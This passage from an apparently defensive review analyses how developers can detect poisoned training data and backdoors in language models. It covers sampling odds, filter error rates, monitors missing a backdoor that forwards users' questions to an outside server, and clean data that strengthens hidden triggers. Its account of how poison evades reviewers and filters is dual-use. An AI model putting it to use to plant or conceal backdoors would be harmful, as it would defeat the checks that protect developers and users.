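Other ways of dividing the sample do not give this guarantee. In an example from the same paper, a shipment has two parts, of 20,000 and 10,000 units, and the inspector wants a 95% chance of catching contamination of 0.5%. A sample of 600, split 400 and 200, achieves this wherever the contamination lies. Shifting five of the sampled units from one part to the other can lower the chance to slightly below 95% if most of the contamination is in the part with the reduced sample.

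When the amount of poison is small, however, the guarantee helps little, because it only matches what a simple random sample would have achieved. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents are in one source of 260,000 documents, which makes up 0.1% of the larger dataset. Three of 3,000 proportional draws come from that source. About one in a thousand of its documents is poisoned, so the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is still about 0.29%. If the auditor instead draws all 3,000 from that source, the chance rises to about 94%.

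This large gain takes no extra reading, but it depends on suspecting the right source. An auditor who picks the wrong one has no chance of finding a poisoned example. If the suspicion is right with probability q, the overall chance is 0.94q, which is higher than 0.29% whenever q is more than about one in 330. A weak hint is therefore enough to justify sampling only one source, but not to make the audit reliable, since a suspicion with a 10% chance of being right gives an overall chance of only about 9%.

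Without a hint about which source is poisoned, concentrating the sample on one source lowers the chance of finding a poisoned document. If the dataset consists of a thousand equal sources and the auditor draws all 3,000 documents from one picked at random, the chance is about 0.09%, a third of what proportional allocation gives. The chance is lower because the right source would yield almost three poisoned documents on average, when one is enough to raise the alarm, and spreading the draws across sources avoids these redundant finds.

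As a compromise, auditors can give every part its proportional share of draws and add extra ones where the risk seems greatest. Lane and colleagues recommend this for goods whose contamination would have worse consequences, and the guarantee still holds because every part receives at least its proportional share. For training data, the extra draws could go to pages that strangers can edit or to a contractor with no track record. The IPPC accepts targeted sampling when the only aim is to find a pest, but warns that the results can't be used to state the infestation rate of the whole shipment. Similarly, a developer who reads 3,000 documents from one suspect website and finds nothing can't infer from them how much of the whole dataset is poisoned.

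*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) shows how much targeted checks can help when the inspector knows where to look. In its setting, a client pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the company did the work honestly. The client recomputes a random selection of blocks, which are small pieces of the training computation, and the chance of catching the company follows the same formula as for poisoned documents. Swapping in malicious training data affects the input blocks, where data enters the computation. When a tenth of the training examples were malicious, checking 20% of all blocks at random gave a 35.9% chance of detection. Checking at half that rate, but only among the input blocks, gave a 97.8% chance.

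Unlike someone auditing a web crawl, the client knows where tampering must show up and can use a digital fingerprint of the original data to detect any substitution. The paper advises clients to wait until training has finished before revealing which blocks they will check. Otherwise, the company could behave honestly only in those blocks. For the same reason, a developer should choose the sample after a supplier has handed over the data.

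Auditors also need to draw documents one at a time. Reading a run of neighbouring documents is more convenient, but neighbours may come from the same website, so poisoned documents may be clustered. Suppose an auditor of the smaller dataset reads 30 random runs of 100 documents. If the poisoned documents are scattered, the chance of seeing one is still 6.1%. If they fill three of the dataset's 120,000 runs, the chance is 30 × 3 / 120,000, or 0.075%. The auditor would read the same number of poisoned documents on average in both cases, but clustered ones would come in one large batch or not at all. Drawing 3,000 documents individually keeps the chance at 6.1% however closely the poisoned documents cluster.

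### Do audits get weaker as datasets grow?

The comparison between 12 million and 260 million documents suggests that the chance of drawing a poisoned document will fall towards zero if datasets keep growing but attackers don't need more poisoned documents and auditors can't read more documents. Each of these three assumptions can be disputed.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may rise for harder behaviours or for datasets larger than those tested, which would make the poison easier to find by sampling. With 2,500 poisoned documents in the larger dataset, a sample of 3,000 would have a 2.8% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 311,000 documents instead of 3.1 million. The agent backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied was even easier to sample. It usually took about 1,000 poisoned examples, and their largest clean set held 3,181, so a random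 sample of eleven examples from that mixture would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

A fixed-size sample becomes less likely to contain a poisoned document as the dataset grows, as long as the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows more slowly than the dataset. If that number grew with the square root of the dataset's size, 250 documents in the smaller dataset would become about 1,160 in the larger one, and the chance that a 3,000-document sample contains at least one would still fall from 6.1% to 1.3%. The chance stays the same only if the attacker needs a constant share of the data, as may be the case for the general damage that Halder and colleagues studied.

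Pretraining datasets keep growing and are already far larger than those in the poisoning experiments. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of about 10.6 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens in its first stage and 3.2 trillion more in later ones. RedPajama-v2, a public web collection that *UltraX* (2026) drew on, contains about 30 trillion. If a dataset of 10.6 trillion tokens consisted of 1,000-token documents, and 250 poisoned documents were still enough to backdoor the model, a random sample of 3,000 documents would include a poisoned one about once in 14,000 audits. For a 95% chance of including at least one, auditors would have to read 126 million documents.

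These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because an auditor only needs to sample from the distinct documents that an attacker could have reached. Developers sometimes train on the same text more than once. *Manacá-1B* was trained for about two passes over 20.1 billion tokens, so counting every token seen in training would double the apparent size of the dataset. An auditor can also exclude sources that outsiders could not have altered, but this often helps only modestly. Excluding all the legal and legislative text in that dataset would raise the chance of drawing a poisoned document from the rest by only about a third.

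Sampling is a realistic safeguard for post-training datasets of around 100,000 examples. If 50 of those examples are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 5,800, which one person could read in about seven weeks of full-time work at three minutes each. If only 20 examples were poisoned, a sample of 3,000 would have a 46% chance of including at least one.

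Some post-training sets are much bigger than this. SmolLM3's contained 37.5 billion tokens, about three times the pretraining data of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained on the standard amount. If its examples averaged 1,000 tokens and 50 were poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of including a poisoned one. This calculation applies the count of 50 to a set far larger than the 100,000 examples for which there is evidence, but it shows that post-training sets are not always small enough to check.

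The assumption that reading budgets stay the same is roughly true of people, but it is the weakest premise if software does the reading, as it did for Lamerton and Roger. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a language model could read the 3.1 billion tokens needed in the larger example for about $3,100, and the entire 260 billion for $260,000. Even the 1.2% sample of a 10.6-trillion-token dataset would cost about $126,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

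At such prices, a developer may have no reason to sample. How well screening works then depends on how many poisoned documents the model detects and how many clean ones it flags for a person to review. So the argument is strong against relying on people to read a small random sample of pretraining data, but it does not rule out automated checks of the whole dataset.

### Finding one poisoned document does not remove the others

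An audit that finds poisoned documents can still leave most of them in the training data. A sample large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents contains three of them on average. Deleting those three leaves 247. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. To get down to that number by deleting only the poisoned documents in the sample, an auditor would have to read 60% of the data, even if they recognised every poisoned document they read.

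Plant inspectors avoid this problem by rejecting the whole shipment after a single find. Lane and colleagues insist on this even when the contamination is found in only one part, because their sampling design guarantees a chance of detection only for the shipment as a whole, and the inspector has not examined the other parts closely enough to pass them separately. A developer can follow the same rule for a fine-tuning set from one contractor, but throwing away an entire web crawl would be very expensive.

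If the larger dataset held only 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in 300 random samples of 3,000 documents would include one, so finding one suggests that there may be far more than 250. Extrapolating from one in 3,000 gives about 87,000 in the dataset, but an estimate based on a single find is very rough.

Once found, a poisoned example can also help locate others. *SAGE* (2026) presents a method that uses a few confirmed poisoned images and some confirmed clean ones to search a dataset for similar poison. Against three kinds of attack, two confirmed poisoned images were enough to recover most of the rest, provided the clean images were balanced across categories. The method needed about five poisoned images when the clean ones were chosen without regard to category.

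The choice of clean examples made an even bigger difference to the number of mistakes. The method wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images with balanced examples and about 1,500 to 2,200 with unbalanced ones, and with unbalanced examples it sometimes also found less of the poison. These results are for images. How well a similar search through text worked would depend on how closely the remaining poisoned documents resembled the one the auditor had found.

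## Recognising a poisoned example during inspection

An audit that draws a poisoned document achieves nothing if the reader takes it for a clean one. Suppose the reader recognises each poisoned document with probability s. A document then raises the alarm only if the sample includes it, which has probability n/N, and the reader also recognises it. In the formula for random samples, s·n/N therefore takes the place of n/N:

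chance of recognising at least one poisoned document ≈ 1 − (1 − s·n/N)^K

With 250 poisoned documents and a 1% sample, a reader who recognises every poisoned document has a 92% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to 71% for a reader who recognises only half of them. That reader has to read twice as much to have the same chance of finding one, so for a 95% chance they would need to read 2.4% of the data instead of 1.2%.

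The formula assumes that the reader's chance of recognising each poisoned document is independent of the others, which is optimistic. One attacker's documents may resemble each other, and a reader who overlooks the first will then probably overlook the rest. In the extreme case, the reader has a 50% chance of recognising all of them and a 50% chance of recognising none. Reading the 1% sample would then reveal the poisoning only 46% of the time, and reading the entire dataset would raise that to 50%.

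### People and language models as reviewers

*SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 kinds of attack and missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that still had correct labels. If people missed the same share of poisoned text, a 1% sample would have a 30% chance of exposing 250 poisoned documents, and auditors would have to read 8.5% of the dataset to have a 95% chance. But the attackers had changed those images too slightly for the eye to notice, and some poisoned text would be much easier to spot.

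For text, the evidence comes mainly from language models that stand in for human readers. When Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate their samples of 100 transcripts, they did not tell it what to look for. They counted only the top rating as a flag and checked the monitor's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really were poisoned:

| Poison rate | Transcripts with the top rating | Poisoned | Clean |
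|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Precision fell from 71% to 33% because there were fewer poisoned examples to find. The number of false alarms stayed at two, so the monitor did not obviously get worse.

The three samples together would have contained about 22 poisoned transcripts on average, so roughly 40% of them received the top rating, though this is a rough estimate from very small numbers. The task was also fairly easy. The backdoored behaviour was to encourage extreme and harmful acts, which any reader would find alarming, and implanting such a complex behaviour takes many training examples, so there were many poisoned transcripts to find.

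A backdoor that does nothing visibly harmful is harder to spot. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes one that made a model forward users' questions to an outside server. The researchers ran Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier, on 409 transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, a stage that can strengthen an existing backdoor. It flagged 13 transcripts, none of which contained the forwarding. Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect toxic and harmful content, not requests to a server.

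A Claude Haiku model did only slightly better as an auditor, even after the researchers refined its instructions several times. It checked 1% of the transcripts and flagged 22, only one of them correctly, for a precision of 4.5%. If it read about as many transcripts as the classifier did, the 21 mistakes amount to a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. Precision does not measure how many poisoned examples the auditor missed.

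Lai and colleagues think that a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls (the commands through which an agent acts outside the conversation) would probably have caught the forwarding, while a general review for harmful content could miss it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the auditor's final instructions already included flagging unrequested calls to outside servers. For this behaviour, a program that lists every outside address the model contacted might work better than any reader of transcripts, since nobody would have to judge which transcripts look odd.

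### Screening the whole dataset

Software that reads every document removes the luck of the draw. What matters then is its recall, the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of clean documents it flags. If p is the poison rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When p is tiny, even a very small f can produce far more false flags than correct ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Suppose a filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate runs on 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and about 260,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. At three minutes per document, one person would need about six and a half years to check all the flags.

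The total number of flags would not reveal the attack either. The same filter would flag about 260,000 documents in a clean dataset, and that total would typically vary by chance by about 500 in either direction. The 248 correct flags would fall within this variation.

Such a filter would still be very useful, because a developer could delete every flagged document without reading any of them. This would remove 99% of the poison but only 0.1% of the data. The loss would hardly matter if the false alarms were scattered across the dataset, though it might if they were concentrated in one valuable subject.

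To find out whether an attack took place, a developer could instead read a random sample of the flagged documents. Poisoned documents are about 990 times more common among these than in the whole dataset (the filter's 99% recall divided by its 0.1% false-alarm rate). A developer would therefore need to read only about 3,100 flagged documents for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, compared with 3.1 million documents without the filter. This would cut the reading time from 77 years to four weeks, but the reader would still have to recognise the poison.

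Everything depends on whether a filter this good exists. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents one for multimodal data, which combines types such as images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets it averaged 98.4% recall, and its recall never fell below 90%. Three rival filters averaged 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. But its false-alarm rate averaged 5.4%, or 54 times the rate assumed above. The next table applies these error rates, and the rough ones for Lamerton and Roger's monitor, to the same 260 million documents:

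| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed filter | 99% | 0.1% | 248 | 260,000 |
| *TraceGuard* | 98.4% | 5.4% | 246 | 14 million |
| Lamerton and Roger's monitor | about 40% | about 2% | about 100 | over 5 million |

The last two rows are only illustrations, because error rates measured on one kind of data may not hold for a web crawl. With error rates like those of *TraceGuard*, a developer could still delete all the flagged documents, but would lose about a twentieth of the data. To confirm an attack by sampling the flagged documents, the developer would have to read about 170,000 of them.

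Results on text can be much worse. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge caught none of the poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set.

Combining filters can reduce the number of documents people have to read. If an equally accurate second filter checked the 260,000 documents flagged by the assumed filter, and the two made mistakes independently, about 245 poisoned documents and 260 clean ones would remain. One person could read those in under a week. Real filters are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because both may flag the same unusual but clean document.

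Developers' existing data-quality filters are a poor substitute because they mostly check a document's form. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a public code-cleaning pipeline on the output of a service that deliberately feeds faulty code to web crawlers. The pipeline kept 93.6% of that output, compared with 95.0% of real code.

Similarly, Graf and colleagues found that standard filters kept 5.5% of web pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with natural comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds at about the same rate, so the remaining data was nearly as poisoned as the original.

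### Detection scores and the models trained afterwards

Catching poisoned examples is useful only if the model trained on the remaining data is safer. Two papers from October 2026 describe retraining models on cleaned image data.

*SAGE*'s search for similar poison starts, in the standard set-up, from 22 images that an expert has checked, two of them poisoned and twenty clean. A network trained on a separate image collection turns each image into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two images are. Every unchecked image x then receives a score, which is a weighted vote of the checked ones:

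score(x) = Σ w_j·g_j / Σ w_j, with w_j = e^(τ·similarity(x, j))

Here g_j is 1 if checked image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much extra weight the closest matches get in the vote. The method removes any image that scores at least 0.5. It doesn't need to train anything on the 22 checked images, which would be far too few.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, with 500 of them poisoned. Against attacks that use no trigger and aim to get one chosen image misclassified, it found at least 480 of the 500 on average and held attack success to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. That share was fairly low because poison made up 1% of the data. With the same error rates and a poison rate of one in a million, the method would raise thousands of false alarms for every poisoned image it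 caught.

The method was less effective against backdoors. Without a defence, four backdoor attacks succeeded on 90% to 94% of test images with the trigger. After cleaning and retraining, they still succeeded on 13% to 46%. Another defence brought three of the four down to 10% or less, but the resulting models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

A defence can miss most of the poisoned images and still stop an attack, as a comparison between *SAGE* and a rival method, EPIC, shows. Both reduced the success rate of one attack without a trigger to 5%. *SAGE* removed about 900 images, including 480 of the poisoned ones. EPIC removed about 20,000 images, 40% of the dataset, and only about 60 of them were poisoned. EPIC's low recall would wrongly suggest that the attack succeeded, and the attack success rate doesn't reflect the loss of nearly 20,000 clean images.

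Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined this problem more directly. Their attacker changes only labels, for example by marking pictures of dogs as cats. For each of the four pairs of classes they attacked, changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 was enough to create a backdoor that worked on more than 94% of test images with the trigger. They compared detection methods by using each to delete the same number of images and then retraining the model.

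Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. For an attack meant to make a model classify dogs as cats, an established method called Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.959, and Dey and Islam's method had 0.951. Yet the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after cleaning with Confident Learning and 25.7% after cleaning with their method. On two of the four class pairs, the backdoor worked more than twice as often after cleaning with the detector that had the higher AUROC.

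This happens because AUROC reflects the whole ranking, while a developer deletes only the top of it, here about 5% of the images. Confident Learning put most poisoned images in the suspicious half but fewer of them at the very top. A developer should therefore judge a filter by how much poison it catches within the amount of data they are willing to lose.

The same experiments suggest that a model used to inspect data should not be trained on that data. One simple check compares each image's label with those of the most similar images. When Dey and Islam measured similarity with a model trained on the altered labels, the check's AUROC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, because the model had learned to represent mislabelled images as similar to others with the same label. With a public image model not trained on those labels, the AUROC was 0.967.

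Catching more poisoned examples also stopped helping beyond some point. In a test with an attacker who knew about the defence, one method caught 45% of the altered labels and another caught 28%, but over three training runs the backdoor's success rates in the retrained models were too close to tell apart.

These results don't show how well such methods would work on text. Dey and Islam used one image collection and one type of network, and *SAGE* states that data other than images would probably need a separate evaluation. But AUROC was misleading for an arithmetical reason that applies to any kind of data.

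### How much poison a filter must remove

A filter can stop a backdoor without catching every poisoned document if the backdoor needs a minimum number of them to work. In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, which were too few to create the backdoor. More generally, if an attacker places K poisoned documents and T are too few to work, the filter needs a recall of at least 1 − T/K. If T is 100, the required recall is 80% for 500 poisoned documents, 90% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000.

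The developer knows neither K nor T, and an attacker who can place more documents can make up for what a weak filter removes. Average recall can also mislead, as it can for human readers, because a filter that catches 60% of poison across many kinds of attack may catch nearly all of one attacker's documents and almost none of another's.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, because small amounts of poison are enough and ordinary prose offers a filter little to notice. Their own results are a little more encouraging. They trained 4-billion-parameter agents on different amounts of poison, which is equivalent to having filtered some of it out at random. These are the shares of prompts on which the backdoor appeared in at least one of 32 tries, after all training and with the weaker of their two triggers:

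| Poisoned documents | Share of the largest amount removed | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | none | 20.0% |
| about 50,000 | 90% | 0.8% |
| about 2,500 | 99.5% | 1.4% |

Removing 90% of the poison would have cut the share of affected prompts to a twenty-fifth of its original level. Removing much more would not have reduced it further. However, each row is a single training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal in the last two rows to chance. They did not test the stronger trigger with smaller amounts of poison. It affected 92.7% of prompts at the full amount, so partial filtering might leave much more of that backdoor in place.

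Whether partial removal is good enough depends on the harm the backdoor can do. Occasional gibberish is a nuisance, but an agent that runs an attacker's command on 0.8% of prompts is still dangerous. Demanding near-perfect recall is reasonable for such behaviour, though a filter with lower recall is well worth running.

The image experiments support the same conclusion. On a second collection, *SAGE* found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, yet attack success fell from 30% to 10%. This is weak evidence because the drop was from six successes in 20 trials to two.

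### Records and controls on sources

A developer can also reduce the risk without recognising any poison, by controlling where the data comes from. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. They argue that provenance, the record of where each part of the pretraining data came from, should count as part of a model's security.

Comment sections are an obvious place to look first for poisoned text. Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined. Quality filters let planted comments through almost as readily as natural ones, so removing all comments would be a more dependable defence against this route than trying to tell them apart. However, this would also remove a good deal of genuine discussion, and attackers could still use other routes, such as pages they own.

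Provenance records also make filters more useful because they can narrow the search to documents with a higher base rate of poisoning. Suppose the records show that outsiders could have altered only 1% of the 260 million documents, and suppose all 250 poisoned ones are in that part. Running the filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate on only that part would produce about 2,600 false alarms instead of 260,000, and about one flag in twelve would be correct. One person could check all the flagged documents in about a month.

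After finding a poisoned document, a developer can use the same records to remove everything that came from its website or contributor. This helps because sampling typically finds a few poisoned documents and misses the rest. It also removes poisoned examples that look harmless on their own, which someone reading documents one at a time could not be expected to recognise.

But the value of a record of origin depends on how trustworthy the source is. The record can show that a contractor supplied an example, but not that the contractor was honest. It may also attribute a stranger's comment to the respectable site that published it. Records therefore need to identify who wrote each part of a page where possible, and developers still have to screen data from trusted sources.

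## Examples that do harm only alongside clean data

Human reviewers and most filters judge training examples one at a time. This makes sense only if an example's harm doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. Research on training data attribution, which estimates how individual examples affect a trained model, gives reason to doubt this assumption.

Many attribution methods estimate a group's effect by scoring each example separately and adding up the scores. *Simfluence* (2023) objects that examples can be redundant and that their effects can depend on order and combination. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) gives the example of two near-duplicates that may each look highly influential, even though adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also starts from the observation that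 an example's usefulness can depend on the other training data.

Examples that do nothing by themselves can become harmful in combination with others, which is worrying for an auditor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can happen with backdoors, even when the other examples are entirely clean. Near-duplicates show the opposite pattern, with less effect together than their separate scores suggest.

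### German learned from lists of numbers

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. To make the poisoned examples, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists for users with other names or no name, without the instruction about German.

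The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them everyday questions. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. After training on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the name Michael and on none of the control prompts, which had another name or no name.

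The larger dataset also meant longer training, so the team checked whether that was the cause. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as were used on the full mixture, still produced no German. A shortage of poisoned lists didn't explain the result either. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of answers were in German, and German answers were about as common for names the model had never seen in training as for Michael.

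The team also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second set of runs at the same share averaged only 36.7%.

A random sample of 3,000 from the mixture of 105,000 would include about 143 of these poisoned examples. But a reader would see only lists of numbers, so the chance of recognising a poisoned one would be close to zero. Counting names wouldn't help either. Half of the clean lists came with one of ten names, so each of those names appeared about 5,000 times, as often as Michael.

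Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) similarly write in *GhostBusters* that language models can judge documents well when the behaviour is obvious from the text, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

### Visible poison and an image classifier

The result would matter less if it depended on subliminal learning from signals hidden in numbers, so Clarke and colleagues also tried data in which the poison was visible. In one experiment, 600 poisoned examples used obsolete 19th-century bird names. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered unrelated questions like a person of that century 8.1% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. When 20,000 clean examples with current bird names were added, the figure was 71.9%. The language model that scored the answers was lenient. The researchers checked 220 answers it had counted,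 all from another model in the same experiment, and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic case, inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for an unwanted behaviour to the training examples that show it, so that the model will not behave that way without the request. The examples here were answers that gamed the grading of small tasks. After training on 970 of them, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the request was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. Training on a mix of 194 of these examples and 776 clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. The rate was 4.5% under an ordinary prompt, so a routine test would have found nothing unusual. This can happen without an attacker, because the trigger is a phrase that a developer might add for safety.

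The best-controlled experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested whether the patch would make the network misread those four digits, which they had never poisoned. It read 9.8% of them as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, it was at most 0.3%.

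Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead gave 6.2%, so the amount of clean data was not the cause. Training length was not the cause either, since every run took 1,500 steps. With more clean data, each poisoned image appeared in training less often, about 8 times instead of 38.

However, the poison also did considerable harm on its own. Without the clean images, the network also misclassified 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7, which any test on those digits would reveal. Adding the clean images removed this fault and strengthened the hidden one.

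### Why clean examples can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues propose that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Every poisoned list comes with both a request for numbers and the name Michael, so either could account for the list's unusual trait. Fine-tuning on these examples alone mostly ties the trait to the request, which is the more prominent feature. Everyday questions do not ask for numbers, so the trait never appears. The clean lists come with the same kind of request but lack the trait, which rules out the request as the explanation and leaves the name.

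The paper expresses this as a ridge regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight and penalises large weights. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fraction of the trait that the model is expected to show when the trigger appears in an ordinary prompt is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The penalty has the same effect as adding examples without the trait. The constant a is the number of these that contain only the task, and c is the number that contain only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c because the task is the stronger feature, and they use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

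With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. The next table compares the formula, with q = 1, with the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | L | German answers to prompts with the trigger |
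|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 0.03 | 0% |
| 100,000 | none | 0.03 | at most 4% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.21 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |

The order is right, but L does not predict the percentage in the last column. The paper assumes only that the percentage rises with L, so the closeness of 0.76 and 72% is a coincidence. With 5,000 lists of each kind, the formula gives 0.63, but in one such run German answers never exceeded 14%.

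Some results contradict the formula. Poisoned examples alone can have a large effect, though the formula implies they never can, however many there are. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, answered Michael in German 76% of the time at its peak after training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, and 100% of the time with 200,000. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the backdoor was weaker with more of both kinds of data, though the formula implies it should always be stronger. The trait appeared in 70% of answers with about 4,700 poisoned and 95,000 clean examples, but in only 26% with 150,000 of each.

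Measurements inside two of the Qwen models support the general idea better. The researchers measured how a direct instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's internal state, then measured how far training shifted the model in the same direction. The instruction produced a shift of 736. Training on poisoned lists alone produced a shift of 100 on prompts with the name Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, too little to change the model's answers. Training on the mixture of poisoned and clean lists produced a shift of 600 for Michael and almost none for other names. We would expect this pattern if the poisoned lists alone taught a weak, general tendency towards German and the clean lists tied it to the name.

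### How far the result extends

The experiments used language models with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves. They did not test pretraining, so there is no evidence that the effect occurs in a web crawl.

Nearly all the language-model experiments used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may matter a lot for the number lists. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25,800 number lists from a model that had been told to love cats. With the smallest low-rank adapter, the trained model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. They found that full fine-tuning can transfer such a preference but needs far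 more data.

When Clarke and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on Gemma, all nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, but six later lost the behaviour completely. Training also updated all of the digit network's parameters, and its backdoor was still present at the end. So the strengthening effect of clean data does not depend on low-rank adaptation, although the figures for number lists may depend on it.

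The backdoor also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Qwen3-8B did not learn it from 400 poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones. Near that threshold, more clean data weakened the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, its highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% alongside 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% alongside 200,000, when most training batches contained no poisoned lists.

Unrelated clean data had little or no effect in most settings. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers, and similar data had no effect in the bird-name experiment. The exception was the experiment with inoculation prompts, where one general instruction dataset raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 9.7%, though a set of mathematics problems did not raise it. Real fine-tuning sets often contain many examples of the same task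 from different sources, so these results offer developers little reassurance. In the number experiment, replacing only half of the clean lists with general instructions weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it.

### Testing a subset and adding clean data

A developer who distrusts one contractor's examples might test them by fine-tuning a model on them alone. In the number experiment, the developer would have found nothing wrong with the 5,000 poisoned lists this way, even knowing the trigger. A better test would train a model on the suspect examples together with the data that will accompany them in the real run. The developer would still need the trigger, or something close to it, to see the backdoor.

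Testing the subset alone is still worthwhile, because much poison shows its effects that way, as it did with the digit network on ordinary images. But if the model behaves well, the developer has learned only that the examples are harmless alone. They may still do harm when mixed with clean data.

Removing whatever distinguishes one source from another may be a more promising defence. Clarke and colleagues took the names out of every example, poisoned and clean, in nine versions of the number experiment. The rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including versions where it had exceeded 90%. They suggest standardising source-identifying templates and tags before mixing data, but have not tested this as a defence. This would be easy to do with a label that a supplier puts on every example, but much harder with a feature that nobody has noticed.

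The experiments also suggest that adding more clean data may not make a dataset safe. Clean data does weaken some poison: Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier subliminal-learning experiment in which the transfer almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model. It made little difference in the work on near-constant poison counts. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, they matched every poisoned example with a refusal to a harmful question that lacked the trigger. The training data therefore always included some contrasting examples, which may be one reason further clean data had so little effect.

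Clean data can also make harmful behaviour harder to notice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing in benign examples can leave a model that still misbehaves, but only in particular contexts. A developer who dilutes a suspect dataset therefore cannot know in advance whether the backdoor will become weaker, stronger or just less visible.

All these results concern clean and poisoned examples that a model sees during the same training run. Clean retraining differs because it continues training without the poisoned examples that reinforced the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

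## What further training on clean data does to a backdoor

Clean retraining can use three kinds of data. Ordinary data, such as more web pages or general instructions and answers, is unrelated to the backdoor. Corrective examples show the right behaviour where the backdoor would produce the wrong one, but do not contain the trigger. For instance, if a backdoor makes a model switch to German, German questions with English answers are corrective examples. A developer who knows or guesses the trigger can also use triggered examples, which pair it with the correct response.

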